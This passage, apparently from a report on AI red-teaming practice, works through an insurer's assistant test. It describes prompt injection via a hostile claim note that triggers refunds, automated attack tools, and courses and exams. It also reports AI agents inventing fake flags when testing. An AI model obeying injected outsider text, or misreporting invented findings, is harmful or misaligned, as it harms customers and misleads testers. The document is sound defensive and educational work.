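In the insurer's report, the class would be "the assistant's model may follow instructions written by outsiders". One instance would be "a hostile claim note leads to a refund", and another might be "a hostile invoice leads the assistant to look up a different customer's claim". Testers should define an instance by its path from input to damage. If they defined it by the attack's wording, 40 phrasings would count as 40 findings, and the insurer could close them all by filtering those phrasings, even though the path remained open.

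The insurer can close each instance by changing the tool, but the class stays open for as long as the model reads text from outsiders. Managers may start skipping an entry that stays open year after year, so the testers should list under it every tool the model can call. The list shows the insurer how much an attack could still achieve, and it changes whenever someone adds a tool. Sinha and colleagues give no evidence that such reports lead to faster repairs.

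### What a retest can show

The evidence needed to close a finding depends on what the insurer changed. For example, if it makes the refund tool take the payee from the customer's login, the testers send the same 50 requests directly to the tool, which should reject all of them. Ordinary code makes the decision, so one clear result for each kind of request is strong evidence. The testers should also check that a genuine refund still works.

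Suppose the insurer only rewrites the system prompt. The first test had 4 successes in 200 conversations, and the retest has none in 200. The true success rate with the new prompt could still be as high as 1.5%. If the new prompt made no difference, all four successes would fall in the first test by chance about 6% of the time. With no successes in 600 retest conversations, that chance falls to 0.4%. Retesting after a change to the model or its prompt therefore takes more trials than the original test.

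The retest also needs new attacks, written by a tester who has read the new prompt, because repeating the old claim note shows only that this note has stopped working. The provider may have updated the model between the two tests, so the testers should run the old system prompt alongside the new one. Otherwise they can't tell whether the insurer's change or the provider's caused the improvement.

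### The written finding

Testers have to keep records of failed attempts as well as successful ones so that their results can be checked. The Microsoft researchers often found that published studies defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the code they released. Mistakes in such figures are often impossible to correct unless someone has logged each attempt in detail. In a test of an assistant, that means saving every message and reply, the passages that retrieval added, the tool calls, the system prompt, the model's version and settings, and the judge's verdict.

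The headings that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, with the measurements added, give the insurer's refund finding the following form.

| Heading | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Copy of the support assistant, with the model version, system prompt and test dates |
| Actor | A stranger who knows the insurer's email address |
| Procedure | Add the attached note to a claim, log in as that customer, and ask about the claim in a new conversation |
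| Result | 4 wrongful refund requests in 200 conversations with one wording (95% interval 0.8% to 5.0%) |
| Judge | The stand-in payment system's log |
| Weakness | The refund tool accepts any payee. The model may follow text from outsiders (open class) |
| Impact | Up to £100 per payment. The tool also accepted 50 of 50 requests sent to it directly |
| Not tested | Whether the email summariser would write such a note, because its vendor hasn't given permission |
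| Repair | Take the payee from the login, check the amount owed and limit daily totals |
| Condition for closing | The tool rejects 50 direct requests that name another payee and still pays a genuine refund |

The "Not tested" line stops the insurer from reading the finding as proof that one email can steal money. It also gives the insurer a reason to press the vendor for permission.

Automated frameworks can write part of the report. In AVISE, a language model summarises the vulnerabilities and recommends repairs. The summary repeats any errors the judge made, so a tester has to check it against the evidence before a client reads it.

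### Faults in someone else's model

The refund finding involves three companies. The insurer owns the tool, the provider owns the model, and the software vendor owns the summariser. Each can truthfully say that another company's part made the attack possible. The insurer should fix its tool without waiting for the others.

Under the scope, the insurer reports flaws in the model to the provider. A useful report includes the wording of the attack, the model version, the number of trials and the effect, with customers' details removed. Vendors sort reports by effect. Under a severity table like Microsoft's, a strange reply goes to the people who deal with content, while the theft of another user's data is rated Critical. A provider may also answer that it already knows about prompt injection and that the insurer gave the assistant too much power. This answer still helps, because the insurer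 then knows not to expect a fix from the provider.

Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to expect disclosure to take longer and involve more parties when a weakness has no patch. The problem is worst with open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing an attack then exposes everyone who uses the model, but keeping it secret leaves them unaware that they need other protections. A tester could publish the class of weakness and the protections that limit it, but withhold the exact wording of the attack.

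Some researchers want separate centres to coordinate disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bounty programmes with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues object that attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems, and that a system can be vulnerable even if each of its components is secure. The refund attack supports this objection, because a centre that handled only AI flaws would catch the model's mistake but miss the tool that will pay anyone who asks.

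### What fix rates measure

The published figures on how many findings clients repair, such as Cobalt's 21% and 38% for serious findings in AI applications, are the testing firms' own data. The rates depend on what each firm counts as fixed. A firm that closes an injection finding after one failed attack will report more repairs than a firm that requires 600 trials. Counting open classes as findings lowers the rate, because no client can ever close them. Clients also choose whether to pay for a retest, and those that do may be more careful than the rest. Someone comparing testing firms should ask each for its rule for closing findings, and for separate figures on flaws in ordinary code and flaws in a model's behaviour.

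## Which skills the work needs, and what automated tools do

To find the insurer's refund problem, a tester has to know that a payment tool should check whom it is paying and that a language model may follow an instruction in a claim note. Web testers learn early to look for missing checks, and people who study language models learn to look for hidden instructions. Practitioners disagree about whether these skills belong to one profession, and the answer affects whom the insurer should hire.

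### The case for one discipline

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, the older practice in computer security. On this view, attacking models is a specialty within cyber red teaming, like attacking cloud services.

Sinha and colleagues argue that a weakness in an AI system is likely to come from the way the model and the layers of conventional software around it depend on one another. Real attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it runs through the model. Since imitating an adversary is the defining feature of red teaming, they conclude that a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, isn't doing the job properly.

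This reasoning works well for failures that involve an attacker, but it is weaker for those that don't, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a person in distress. Sinha and colleagues include such harms in their taxonomy of risks, but the importance of imitating attackers is not a reason to have security teams test for them.

Sinha and colleagues also think that extending cyber red teaming to AI would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again, though they give no cost estimates. Cyber red teaming has decades of practice behind it, including rules of engagement, threat modelling, routes for disclosing flaws, and tool collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, while AI red teaming has no mature equivalent. The claim is more convincing for procedures, which carry over almost unchanged, than for tools, because software for guessing passwords is little help in testing a chatbot.

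Sinha and colleagues also cite precedent, since cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and networked household devices. When cars began to drive themselves, researchers built simulators to estimate how often attacks on a vehicle's network would cause collisions. But Sinha and colleagues accept that AI models differ from other software. Models do jobs that ordinary software does badly, such as translation, and they fail in ways people don't predict, sometimes only in rare situations.

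Sinha and colleagues want cyber red teams to bring in AI specialists, and AI red teams to adopt the security profession's methods. They don't claim that security testers can already do AI red teaming. Cyber red teams will have to adapt in any case, because more and more of the systems they attack contain AI models.

### A comparison of 168 papers

Their main evidence that the two groups work separately is a literature review by several of the same researchers. It covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and recorded which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned.

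| Stage | 99 AI papers | 69 cyber papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-engagement, scanning and vulnerability analysis | None | Better coverage |
| Exploiting conventional software | None | Better coverage |
| Exploiting an AI component | All | None |

The way people label papers probably explains part of why the two professions appear not to overlap in the table. A paper counts as AI red teaming because it describes an attack on AI, so it is not surprising that all 99 do. A security researcher who attacked a model might well label the paper AI rather than cyber. Cyber papers written before companies put models into their products could not have recorded such an attack.

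The review also counted papers rather than engagements, and hired testers seldom publish their work. Microsoft's AI red team scanned the services behind a video application and exploited its outdated FFmpeg component, so at least one AI red team carries out the stages missing from the AI papers. The review is good evidence that researchers in the two fields write separately, but it can't show how many commercial teams already cover both.

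### Separate institutions, or a wider remit

According to Sinha and colleagues, people who want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI flaws think AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. They also fear that the structures used in security would stifle the work while the technology is changing quickly.

The skills a testing team needs are partly a separate question from which institutions handle its reports. A team can mix web testers and model specialists even if its reports on AI flaws go to a separate centre. On skills, Sinha and colleagues reasonably reply that people can build a secure system out of insecure components if they add the right controls. For example, the model in the insurer's assistant will always be open to manipulation, and the most effective repair is an ordinary check in the refund tool. A tester who understood only the model might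 recommend a better model and leave the tool unchanged.

Other critics think both professions define the job too narrowly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* objects to testing only finished models. It traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812. After intelligence failures in the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israel set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to dispute prevailing assumptions.

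The paper proposes red teaming at a micro level, which covers the model, and a macro level, which covers the whole life of a system in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. At the insurer, the team would have asked, before anyone built a chat assistant, whether it should be able to issue refunds. The macro level needs managers, lawyers and people who know the business, as well as technical staff. Digital Government Hub's summary of the report *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* goes further and calls for public involvement and attention to imbalances of power.

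Sinha and colleagues also think that testing only the model is too narrow. They cite critics who fault jailbreak researchers for chasing small gains in attack success rate without asking whether someone could find the same content with a web search. Sinha and colleagues would extend testing mainly to the software around the model, while *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also includes the organisation and society around it. This wider scope catches mistakes that no penetration test could correct, but it is hard to write into a ten-day contract. The insurer could hold the inception discussion for each new service itself and hire testers once there is something to attack.

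### Interviews with 22 red teamers

Red teamers' training affects what they look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused datasets for red teaming language models. They identified 107 suitable people, mainly through public repositories, and invited 76, of whom 22 accepted. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students and three came from industry. They worked in eight countries, and all had a background in computer science.

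Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for the ones that work, so they focused on success rates, how much of the space they had covered, and the variety of the attacks. The other two treated it as a classification problem, like detecting hate speech. They started with a definition of unacceptable content and measured results against labelled examples.

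Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They link the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the classification view to natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. Their numbers only loosely fit this explanation. Fourteen participants named language models or natural language processing as their field, so at least 12 of those 14 must have held the search view. Only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning.

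The interviews are more convincing about what participants left out. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages. The other three studied longer conversations. They included the two participants with the classification view, perhaps because their field already worked with dialogue. The third had found that a request a model refuses may succeed when the user hides its purpose and spreads it over several turns.

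People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm, and few challenged it. One who did dropped about 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with their labels. Another participant used mostly illegal requests because he thought they were more serious than fake news about celebrities. A third was working abroad and couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his own country.

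Participants knew they lacked the expertise to make some judgements. One said that only a professional could tell whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

The study excluded projects about security exploits, so it provides little evidence about the testers an insurer would hire. It is still relevant because those testers use public datasets. If the prompts in a testing tool are nearly all single messages about crime, the tool won't reveal an assistant that gives in at the ninth message of a conversation about a burst pipe.

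### The skills behind the insurer's test

The tasks in the insurer's engagement show which skills a team needs.

| Task | Skill | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the refund tool to pay the wrong customer | Web and API testing | First tester |
| Follow a password from a notebook to the model registry | Cloud, network and identity testing | First tester |
| Plant a claim note and see whether the assistant obeys it | Knowledge of how a language model receives instructions, documents and tool results | First tester, after some study |
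| Lower a false claim's fraud score | Machine learning and programming | Second tester |
| Decide how many conversations a retest needs | Basic statistics | Either tester |
| Put refunds and fraud ahead of insults | Threat modelling | Either tester, with the client |
| Write a finding that a developer can reproduce and a manager can understand | Clear reporting | Either tester, with a colleague to check it |
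| Judge whether an altered claim would convince an investigator | Knowledge of insurance fraud | The insurer's own investigators |
| Decide whether the insurer must honour a promise that the assistant made | Contract law | A lawyer |

One person could test the assistant. Most of the work is checking access, logins and stored data, which a good web tester already does. The tester also has to know where outside text enters the model's input, why the model may follow it, and why the same attack gives different results on different days. None of this requires being able to train a language model.

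Testing the fraud model takes more specialised knowledge. A tester has to retrain models, search for realistic changes to a claim, and recognise when an attack works only because the test data is unrepresentative. Some people have both sets of skills, but a client with both kinds of service should expect to hire two testers. They should work together, because one might find a model file that the other knows how to attack.

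The statistics needed for this work are basic but easy to skip. A tester who can calculate a range of plausible success rates and check a judge's errors by hand can avoid most of the mistakes in published studies.

Threat modelling means working out who would attack a system, what they want, and what they have the resources to do. Sinha and colleagues recommend building profiles of likely attackers from records of real attacks, and updating them often. An AI specialist who has never done this may spend days on an attack that no criminal would pay to carry out.

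Testers need outside experts when they can't recognise a failure by looking at it. Sinha and colleagues suggest psychologists or sociologists for tests of psychological harm, and chemists or virologists for tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The insurer's scope includes neither kind of test, so the insurer needs only a fraud investigator and a lawyer, probably for less than a day each.

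Testers may also need outside help with languages. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most testing is still in English and that most employees who do it have limited knowledge of other languages, cultures, law and ethics. A participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked a model in English and in Chinese whether long use of a phone would harm his eyes. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one told him not to worry and to keep using it. Another participant pointed out that an answer can be correct Korean and still sound wrong to a Korean. If the insurer serves customers in several languages, a fluent speaker of each should read some of the replies.

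### How automated tools work

Testers use software to send more attacks than they could write by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that Microsoft had so many AI products, with so many kinds of risk, that fully manual testing became impractical. The company's AI red team therefore developed PyRIT, an open-source Python framework with parts that testers assemble into an attack. Garak, another open-source tool, is closer to a conventional vulnerability scanner and comes with ready-made sets of attacks.

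Tools of this kind share a basic design. In the insurer's refund test, the parts would be as follows:

- The objective is the result the tester wants, such as a payment to someone other than the logged-in customer.
- Prompt variation produces many versions of an attack, by changing the wording, language or format, or by asking another model to rewrite it. Here the tool varies the hostile claim note.
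- The target is the connection to the system under test. It adds the note to a claim, logs in as the invented customer and starts a new conversation.
- The scorer decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may look for certain words, ask a language model, or check a fact. Here it reads the log of the stand-in payment system.
- The log stores every message, reply, setting and score, so that someone can check the result later.

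The simplest tools go through a list of prompts once. Adaptive tools use the target's reply and the score to write the next attempt. Feffer and colleagues turned to an adaptive method in their experiment on instructions because simpler ones had failed. The attacker model's first prompts didn't work when sent unchanged, and neither did methods that give the attacker a few examples of persuasive wording, which were tried against the five targets. Some attacks succeeded with Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model repeatedly revises a prompt using the results of each attempt. A tool that only replays a fixed list may therefore make a 2026 model look safer than it is.

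*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how automated red teaming has developed. Early systems treated jailbreaking as an optimisation problem and learned from feedback, at first against image generators and then against video generators. Another approach trains the attacking model, using a stand-in for the real target. The newest tools are agents, which plan an attack, remember earlier results and use other software.

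Refinement quickly uses up a test's message limit. If each conversation takes five messages and the tool makes 20 revisions, one refined attack takes 100 messages, so 300 of them would use up the insurer's limit of 30,000. The models that write and score the attacks also cost money. Refinement finds a wording that works, but it doesn't measure how often that wording works. To measure that, the testers repeat the same wording in new conversations.

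### What the tools miss

A tool attacks only the target that someone connects to it. The testers found the insurer's email summariser by emailing a phrase about a purple canoe and then searching for that phrase. A tool connected to the chat window could have sent 30,000 messages without reaching the summariser.

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that most open-source tools for AI red teaming were research code, which developers often didn't maintain or design for large production systems. The tools also focused on the model and left out much of the software around it. This description doesn't fit every tool, since Microsoft's testers say they use PyRIT heavily. Sinha and colleagues want developers to make AI tools work with existing security tools, so that security teams without much AI expertise can use both.

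The tools a team chooses also determine what it can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares this to testing a bank's security. A tester with lockpicks can check the doors, but the lockpicks would make employees suspicious if the tester tried to talk his way in. If the tools don't match what the bank most needs to protect, the test may give it a false sense of security.

Automated attacks still depend on human choices. Feffer and colleagues point out that a person writes the instructions that every automated attack follows, and that those instructions limit which harms the test can reveal. Changing the instructions takes almost no computing, so testers can easily run the same tool with several different sets.

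### Automated and manual attacks on the same puzzles

The largest comparison of automated and manual attacks comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Players solve each puzzle by extracting a hidden string called a flag. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles that involved language models, made over 400 days up to March 2025. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

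The site didn't record whether a person or a program had sent each message, so the researchers had to infer it. They grouped attempts into sessions and applied simple rules, such as counting any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated. They then trained a classifier on the sessions they had labelled and used two language models to check the sessions most likely to be automated. If either model flagged signs of automation, the researchers counted the session as automated. They found 868 automated sessions out of 19,823.

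The researchers then looked at each combination of a user and a puzzle. The number of manual cases in the table is an estimate based on the paper's averages.

| How the user attacked the puzzle | Cases | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| With both | 187 | 63.1% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles. It did worse on the other five, though often only slightly. On some puzzles, only one or two automated users succeeded.

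These figures don't show that automation caused the difference. Users chose their own method, and people who can write an attack program may be more skilled or persistent anyway. The number of requests was also the classifier's strongest sign of automation, so a session could be labelled automated partly because it had many attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, against 8.0 per manual one. The 472.5 average can't apply to all 868 automated sessions, since they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the dataset's total leaves about 70 per automated session, still roughly nine times the manual average.

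Automated tools have the advantage of persistence. In one puzzle, a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table. One program failed 613 times before a small change of wording made the chatbot reveal the table's contents, and few people would have continued that long. In another puzzle, a person got the flag on the twelfth message by presenting the request as a riddle.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for successful automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn against reading much into this gap, because people are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. They recommend that people think of promising attacks and then use programs to try variations. Their data don't directly support this sensible advice, since users who combined the two methods solved fewer puzzles than those who relied on automation alone. The combined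 group may have switched methods because their puzzles were harder.

### Language models as testers

Much of the same Dreadnode team also tested whether language models could solve the puzzles on their own. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 70 Crucible puzzles. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human player, could write and run Python, and had up to 100 steps to find the flag. Most models tried every puzzle ten times.

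Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 puzzles at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39, and Llama 3.3 70B solved none. Across all the models, the success rate was 31.7% on easy puzzles and 1.8% on hard ones.

| Kind of puzzle | Number | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 20 | 62.0% |
| Data analysis | 14 | 33.6% |
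| Prompt injection through retrieved documents | 5 | 60.0% |
| Model inversion (recovering training data from a model's output) | 5 | 32.0% |
| System exploitation | 5 | 26.0% |
| Making a model reveal its system prompt | 3 | 0% |

The best model was therefore much better at manipulating other models than at exploiting the systems around them. An insurer that relied on this model alone in 2025 would probably have learned more about its assistant than about its notebook server. However, five puzzles are too few to judge the model's conventional skills with much confidence.

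Dawson and colleagues report that models were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard puzzles, but this probably exaggerates the difference. In the study of automation, researchers counted a person's time from the first attempt to the solution, including breaks, and the human times here seem to have been measured in a similar way. One puzzle took people an average of 41.6 hours and models about a minute. Yet 82% of the people solved it, and few of them can have worked on it for 41 hours.

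The models also submitted 73,182 wrong flags. Some made up strings that looked like flags, and one attempt produced 803 incorrect answers. Crucible checks each answer automatically, so these errors do no harm there. A real service has no flag to check, and an agent that reports a stolen password may have invented it. Testers need to confirm an agent's findings with evidence that doesn't come from the agent, as they do with the insurer's assistant.

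Failed attempts were expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts cost an average of $6.70 each, and the most expensive failed attempt by any model cost $133.35. Nine of the 12 models never solved one very hard puzzle, but the other three each solved it once in ten attempts, using different approaches. Running several attacking models can therefore find more than running one model repeatedly.

All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are far more capable, so the scores are a historical baseline. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes that an agent run the whole test while a human operator sets the strategy. It cites both Dreadnode studies to support this kind of automation, but neither study measured how well such an agent would test a company's live service.

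### Microsoft's case for human judgement

Microsoft's team uses automation every day. Two of the eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from its experience are that automation can help cover more of the risk landscape and that "the human element of AI red teaming is crucial". They say that the tool PyRIT adds to testers' judgement and creativity and has helped the team find important weaknesses faster. This is one team's experience, and they give no figures comparing its work with and without PyRIT.

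In their operations, people had to choose which harm mattered most, recognise persuasive models as a new risk, and plan each step of the chained data theft based on the result of the previous step.

The designers of a Crucible puzzle have already chosen the target, the goal and the way to check success, so the player only has to find an attack that works. The Dreadnode studies therefore don't conflict with Microsoft's experience. In those studies, software did well at searching for an attack once people had defined the problem, while Microsoft's argument is about defining the problem and judging what the result means.

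Newer agents may take over some of that work, such as reading a client's documents and suggesting which tools an attacker would want. But only the insurer can say whether it is more worried about a stolen refund or a leaked medical report, and an agent can't give itself permission to attack the email summariser.

At the insurer, the testers could run the automated attacks overnight so that they don't use up the provider's rate limit during manual testing. In the morning, one tester would read the successes and a sample of the failures, looking for replies the scorer wasn't designed to detect. Suppose the assistant refuses a refund in one failed attempt but mentions a discount code that nobody had told the testers about. The tool would record a failure, but the tester would spend the next hour finding out where the code came from.

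## Courses, practice environments and accreditation

The insurer needs one tester who knows web security and language models, and another who can attack the fraud model. Three training companies offer courses in attacking AI systems, and each course leads to a hands-on exam. The oldest of these exams opened in April 2026, so a good tester may hold none of the certificates.

### OffSec's AI-300

OffSec, which trains penetration testers, offers *AI-300* from $1,749, with 50 to 100 hours of material. It describes the course as advanced, for people with solid security fundamentals and a basic familiarity with AI systems. According to OffSec, the 11 modules cover reconnaissance, agents, groups of agents, retrieval, the Model Context Protocol, the supply chain of datasets and model files, and the servers that run models. One module teaches students to recover sensitive text from embeddings, the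 lists of numbers that retrieval software uses to represent meaning. The last two modules are threat modelling and a full practice engagement.

In the OffSec exam, candidates have 24 hours to attack an imitation company network while a proctor watches, then another 24 hours to submit a report. Six of the network's ten machines form two chains of three, each starting at a machine that outsiders can reach. Both chains lead to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins on a Windows network. Once candidates have broken in, they can also reach a separate machine with an AI weakness. The other two machines have no planted weakness and are there for realism.

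A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, one with a conventional weakness 10, and the domain controller 5. The pass mark is 75 out of 100. The six machines in the chains must total 80 points for the exam to add up to 100, so four of them have AI weaknesses and two have conventional ones. Including the separate machine, AI weaknesses are worth 75 points, so a tester who could exploit only conventional flaws would get at most 25. A candidate who finished one chain, the separate machine and the domain controller would have at most 65, so passing requires breaking in through both entry points.

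Candidates may use any tool. OffSec encourages them to use AI at every stage and warns that the exam will probably be extremely challenging without it. The certificate therefore shows what someone can do with an AI assistant. A client that won't let testers send its data to outside models should ask what they can do without that help.

Anyone who passes earns both the OSAI certificate, which never expires, and OSAI+, which lapses after three years unless the holder completes some continuing education. Attack techniques change quickly, so an employer should check the date on an OSAI certificate.

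### SANS SEC536 and the GIAC certificate

SANS's *SEC536* takes three days with an instructor or 18 hours of self-study. Students should be comfortable with web APIs and general application security. SANS considers a background in machine learning helpful but not required.

The first part of the course explains how a language model processes text, then covers reconnaissance, prompt injection and attacks on image-recognition systems. The second part covers jailbreaks, exposed servers, access flaws in APIs and the theft of model weights. It also covers timing side channels, in which an attacker works out hidden text from how long a service takes to reply. The third part covers agents, web flaws in chat interfaces, and failures of the model's training such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

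The course has 15 labs in 18 hours, an average of 72 minutes each including teaching, so students try a wide range of attacks but don't practise any of them for long. They keep a virtual machine containing the labs and can repeat them afterwards.

SEC536 prepares students for the GIAC AI Penetration Tester exam. GIAC, the certification body linked to SANS, sells the exam only with an affiliated course until general sale begins on 9 February 2027. Candidates work on virtual machines with real tools instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The published objectives are modest for a hands-on exam, since four of the seven require candidates to "be familiar with" a subject and the other three to "understand" it.

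GIAC also has a certificate with a similar name, Offensive AI Analyst, which covers how attackers use AI. The exam has 56 questions, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 67%. An insurer that mixed up the two certificates could hire someone who knows how criminals use AI but has never attacked an AI assistant.

### Hack The Box's path and exam

Hack The Box, which runs a platform for practising hacking, launched its *AI Red Teamer* course with Google in January 2025 (Hack The Box, 2025). The course has 12 modules, and the first two teach the theory of machine learning and how to build models that detect spam and malware. Later modules cover prompt injection, unsafe handling of a model's output, attacks on training data, flaws in the surrounding software, privacy attacks and defences. Three modules are about evasion, far more than in the other two courses.

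Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announced the matching exam on 2 April 2026. Candidates have seven days to assess the AI systems of a simulated company.

Belt's *Retex* describes taking the course and exam as a penetration tester. Mapping a target, chaining small flaws and writing reproducible reports came easily to him, but the mathematics of evasion didn't. He found the module on data attacks and two of the evasion modules the hardest, and sometimes had to look for explanations elsewhere. He advises students to write at least one attack in a blank notebook without copying the lab. This is one person's experience, but it fits the division of work at the insurer, where a good web tester could learn to test the assistant but would struggle with the fraud model.

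One of the evasion modules covers sparse attacks, in which the attacker changes as few features of the input as possible. A fraudster is similarly limited because he controls only a few fields on the claim form. But the module's examples change pixels in images, so a tester still has to learn which changes to a claim are possible and worth making. If the fraud model is a collection of decision trees, the gradient methods in the other hard module won't work on it.

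### The syllabuses against the insurer's test

The table compares the three published syllabuses with the tasks in the insurer's test.

| Task | OffSec AI-300 | SANS SEC536 | Hack The Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Enumeration | Modules on reconnaissance and threat modelling | Lab on reconnaissance, with identification of models | No module of its own |
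| Prompt injection and agents | Modules on agents, groups of agents, retrieval and tools | Labs on injection, memory, agents and tool servers | Modules on injection, output handling and the surrounding software |
| Attacks on trained models | Embeddings, and tampered data or model files | Evasion of image recognition, and theft of models | Three modules on evasion, one on training data, one on privacy |
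| Infrastructure | Module on cloud platforms, model servers and containers | Exposed servers, API flaws and web flaws in chat | Part of one module |
| Measurement | Not listed | Published success rates of jailbreak techniques | Metrics for judging a model's predictions |
| Reporting | Part of the exam, with no module | Listed as a benefit, with no lab | Part of the exam, with no module |

Graduates of the OffSec or SANS course should be able to find the insurer's refund flaw and the password in the notebook, while graduates of the Hack The Box course should be better prepared to test the fraud model. Employers who want one person to do both jobs would have to pay for two courses.

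The courses leave out the work of establishing what a tester may attack. Students don't have to find out that the assistant's provider forbids prompt injection without permission, or hold off testing the email summariser until its vendor agrees. Exam organisers set these rules in advance. OffSec, for instance, bars candidates from downloading files from the exam network, except for material such as password hashes that they need to process on their own machines.

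The gap in measurement training is easier to close than the gap in scoping. SANS tells students how often each jailbreak technique succeeded in other people's tests, but a client needs to know how often an attack works on its own assistant. A tester could learn to calculate the range of plausible success rates and check a judge's errors in a day or two. Learning to negotiate a scope takes longer, and testers usually do it by working beside someone experienced.

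The exams also reward reports that suit conventional flaws better than flaws in a model's behaviour. OffSec wants enough detail for a competent reader to repeat the attacks by copying and pasting. The insurer's hostile claim note led to a wrongful refund request in 4 of 200 conversations, so a developer who pasted it into one conversation would see no such request 98% of the time. A correct report of that finding has to include the number of trials.

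OffSec's (2026) exam report template arranges findings by machine. For each machine, the candidate describes the weakness and the steps of the attack, and proves success by showing the contents of a file called a flag. The template has a summary for managers but no headings for severity, fixes or repeated trials. Candidates must also document their use of AI tools, including their prompts, as thoroughly as any other technique. This requirement would improve many commercial reports, because clients could see exactly what a tester had sent to an outside model.

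### What practice environments train

A practice environment is a system built for people to attack. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into such systems to find hidden strings called flags, and software checks each flag immediately. Crucible, the site used in Dreadnode's studies of automated attacks, works this way. In the Gray Swan contests, players also tried to make AI systems take forbidden actions, and judges decided whether they had succeeded.

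Contests are good training for the attack itself. A player can try many ideas in an evening, see immediately which one worked, and do no real damage. On a live service, a tester may get only a few attempts before someone notices, and may never learn why an attempt failed.

The contest's designer has put a weakness in every puzzle, though, so the player knows that a solution exists and can reasonably keep trying for longer. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the insurer's upload page has a serious flaw, and that a day's work would find such a flaw half the time. The first day has a 25% chance of success. If the tester finds nothing, the chance that a flaw exists falls to one in three, and the second day's chance of success is only 17%. After two fruitless days the next has a 10% chance, and after three about 6%. In a contest with a flaw of the same difficulty, every new day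 has a 50% chance. Contests therefore teach players to persist, but a hired tester with ten days has to learn when to move on and how to report that a search found nothing.

The designer also decides in advance what the player may attack. No client objects halfway through, leaves a component off the list or forgets to mention that a server belongs to another company. The player also does not have to judge whether a result is worth reporting, because only the flag counts.

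The two machines with no planted weakness make OffSec's exam somewhat more realistic, because candidates can waste hours on them. But candidates know there are exactly two, while the insurer's testers don't know how many of the systems they test have no weakness.

A testing firm can teach the missing skills in its own practice sessions. One colleague can play the client, give the testers a diagram that omits a component, and call on the second day to forbid something they are about to do. Another can remove the planted flaw from half of the practice systems, so that "nothing found" is sometimes the right answer. At the end, the testers can report how many times they tried each attack on the model and how many times it succeeded.

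### What a certificate can predict

A practical exam is direct evidence that a certificate holder once carried out the tasks in it, and a 24-hour or seven-day exam is stronger evidence of this than a two-hour question paper. But employers usually want to know whether certificate holders find more of the weaknesses in a real client's systems than other testers with similar experience.

The exam guides and announcements for these certificates include no data on that question. The certificates are too new for much evidence to exist, since OffSec says candidates could first sit its exam on 15 July 2026.

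Accreditation of an exam doesn't show what certificate holders find at work either. CompTIA (2026) announced in August that its SecAI+ certificate meets ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for the quality, validity and impartiality of certification. The certificate covers securing AI systems rather than attacking them. CompTIA's chief product officer called the accreditation independent validation that the exam measures the competencies employers need. This claim is about the exam's content, and the announcement gives no figures on what holders find at work.

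Comparing certificate holders with everyone else would be misleading because the two groups differ before the exam. OffSec aims its course at experienced practitioners, and people who pay for a hard exam in their own time are probably keener than average. If holders did better, their prior experience could be the reason.

A fair study would give certified and uncertified testers with similar experience the same copy of a service containing, for example, 12 planted flaws. Researchers would count the real flaws each tester found, the false alarms, and the findings that a developer could reproduce. If certificate holders found 1.2 more flaws on average, and individual totals had a standard deviation of about two, the study would need about 44 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five days per tester, that is 440 working days, which may be more than a certification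 body would fund when the result is uncertain. Testing the same people before and after a course, with different flaws each time, would cost less.

Until someone runs such a study, an employer can treat a pass as a reason to interview a candidate and base the hiring decision on other evidence. A sample report shows more of the skills that the exams omit.

### Claims of a skills shortage

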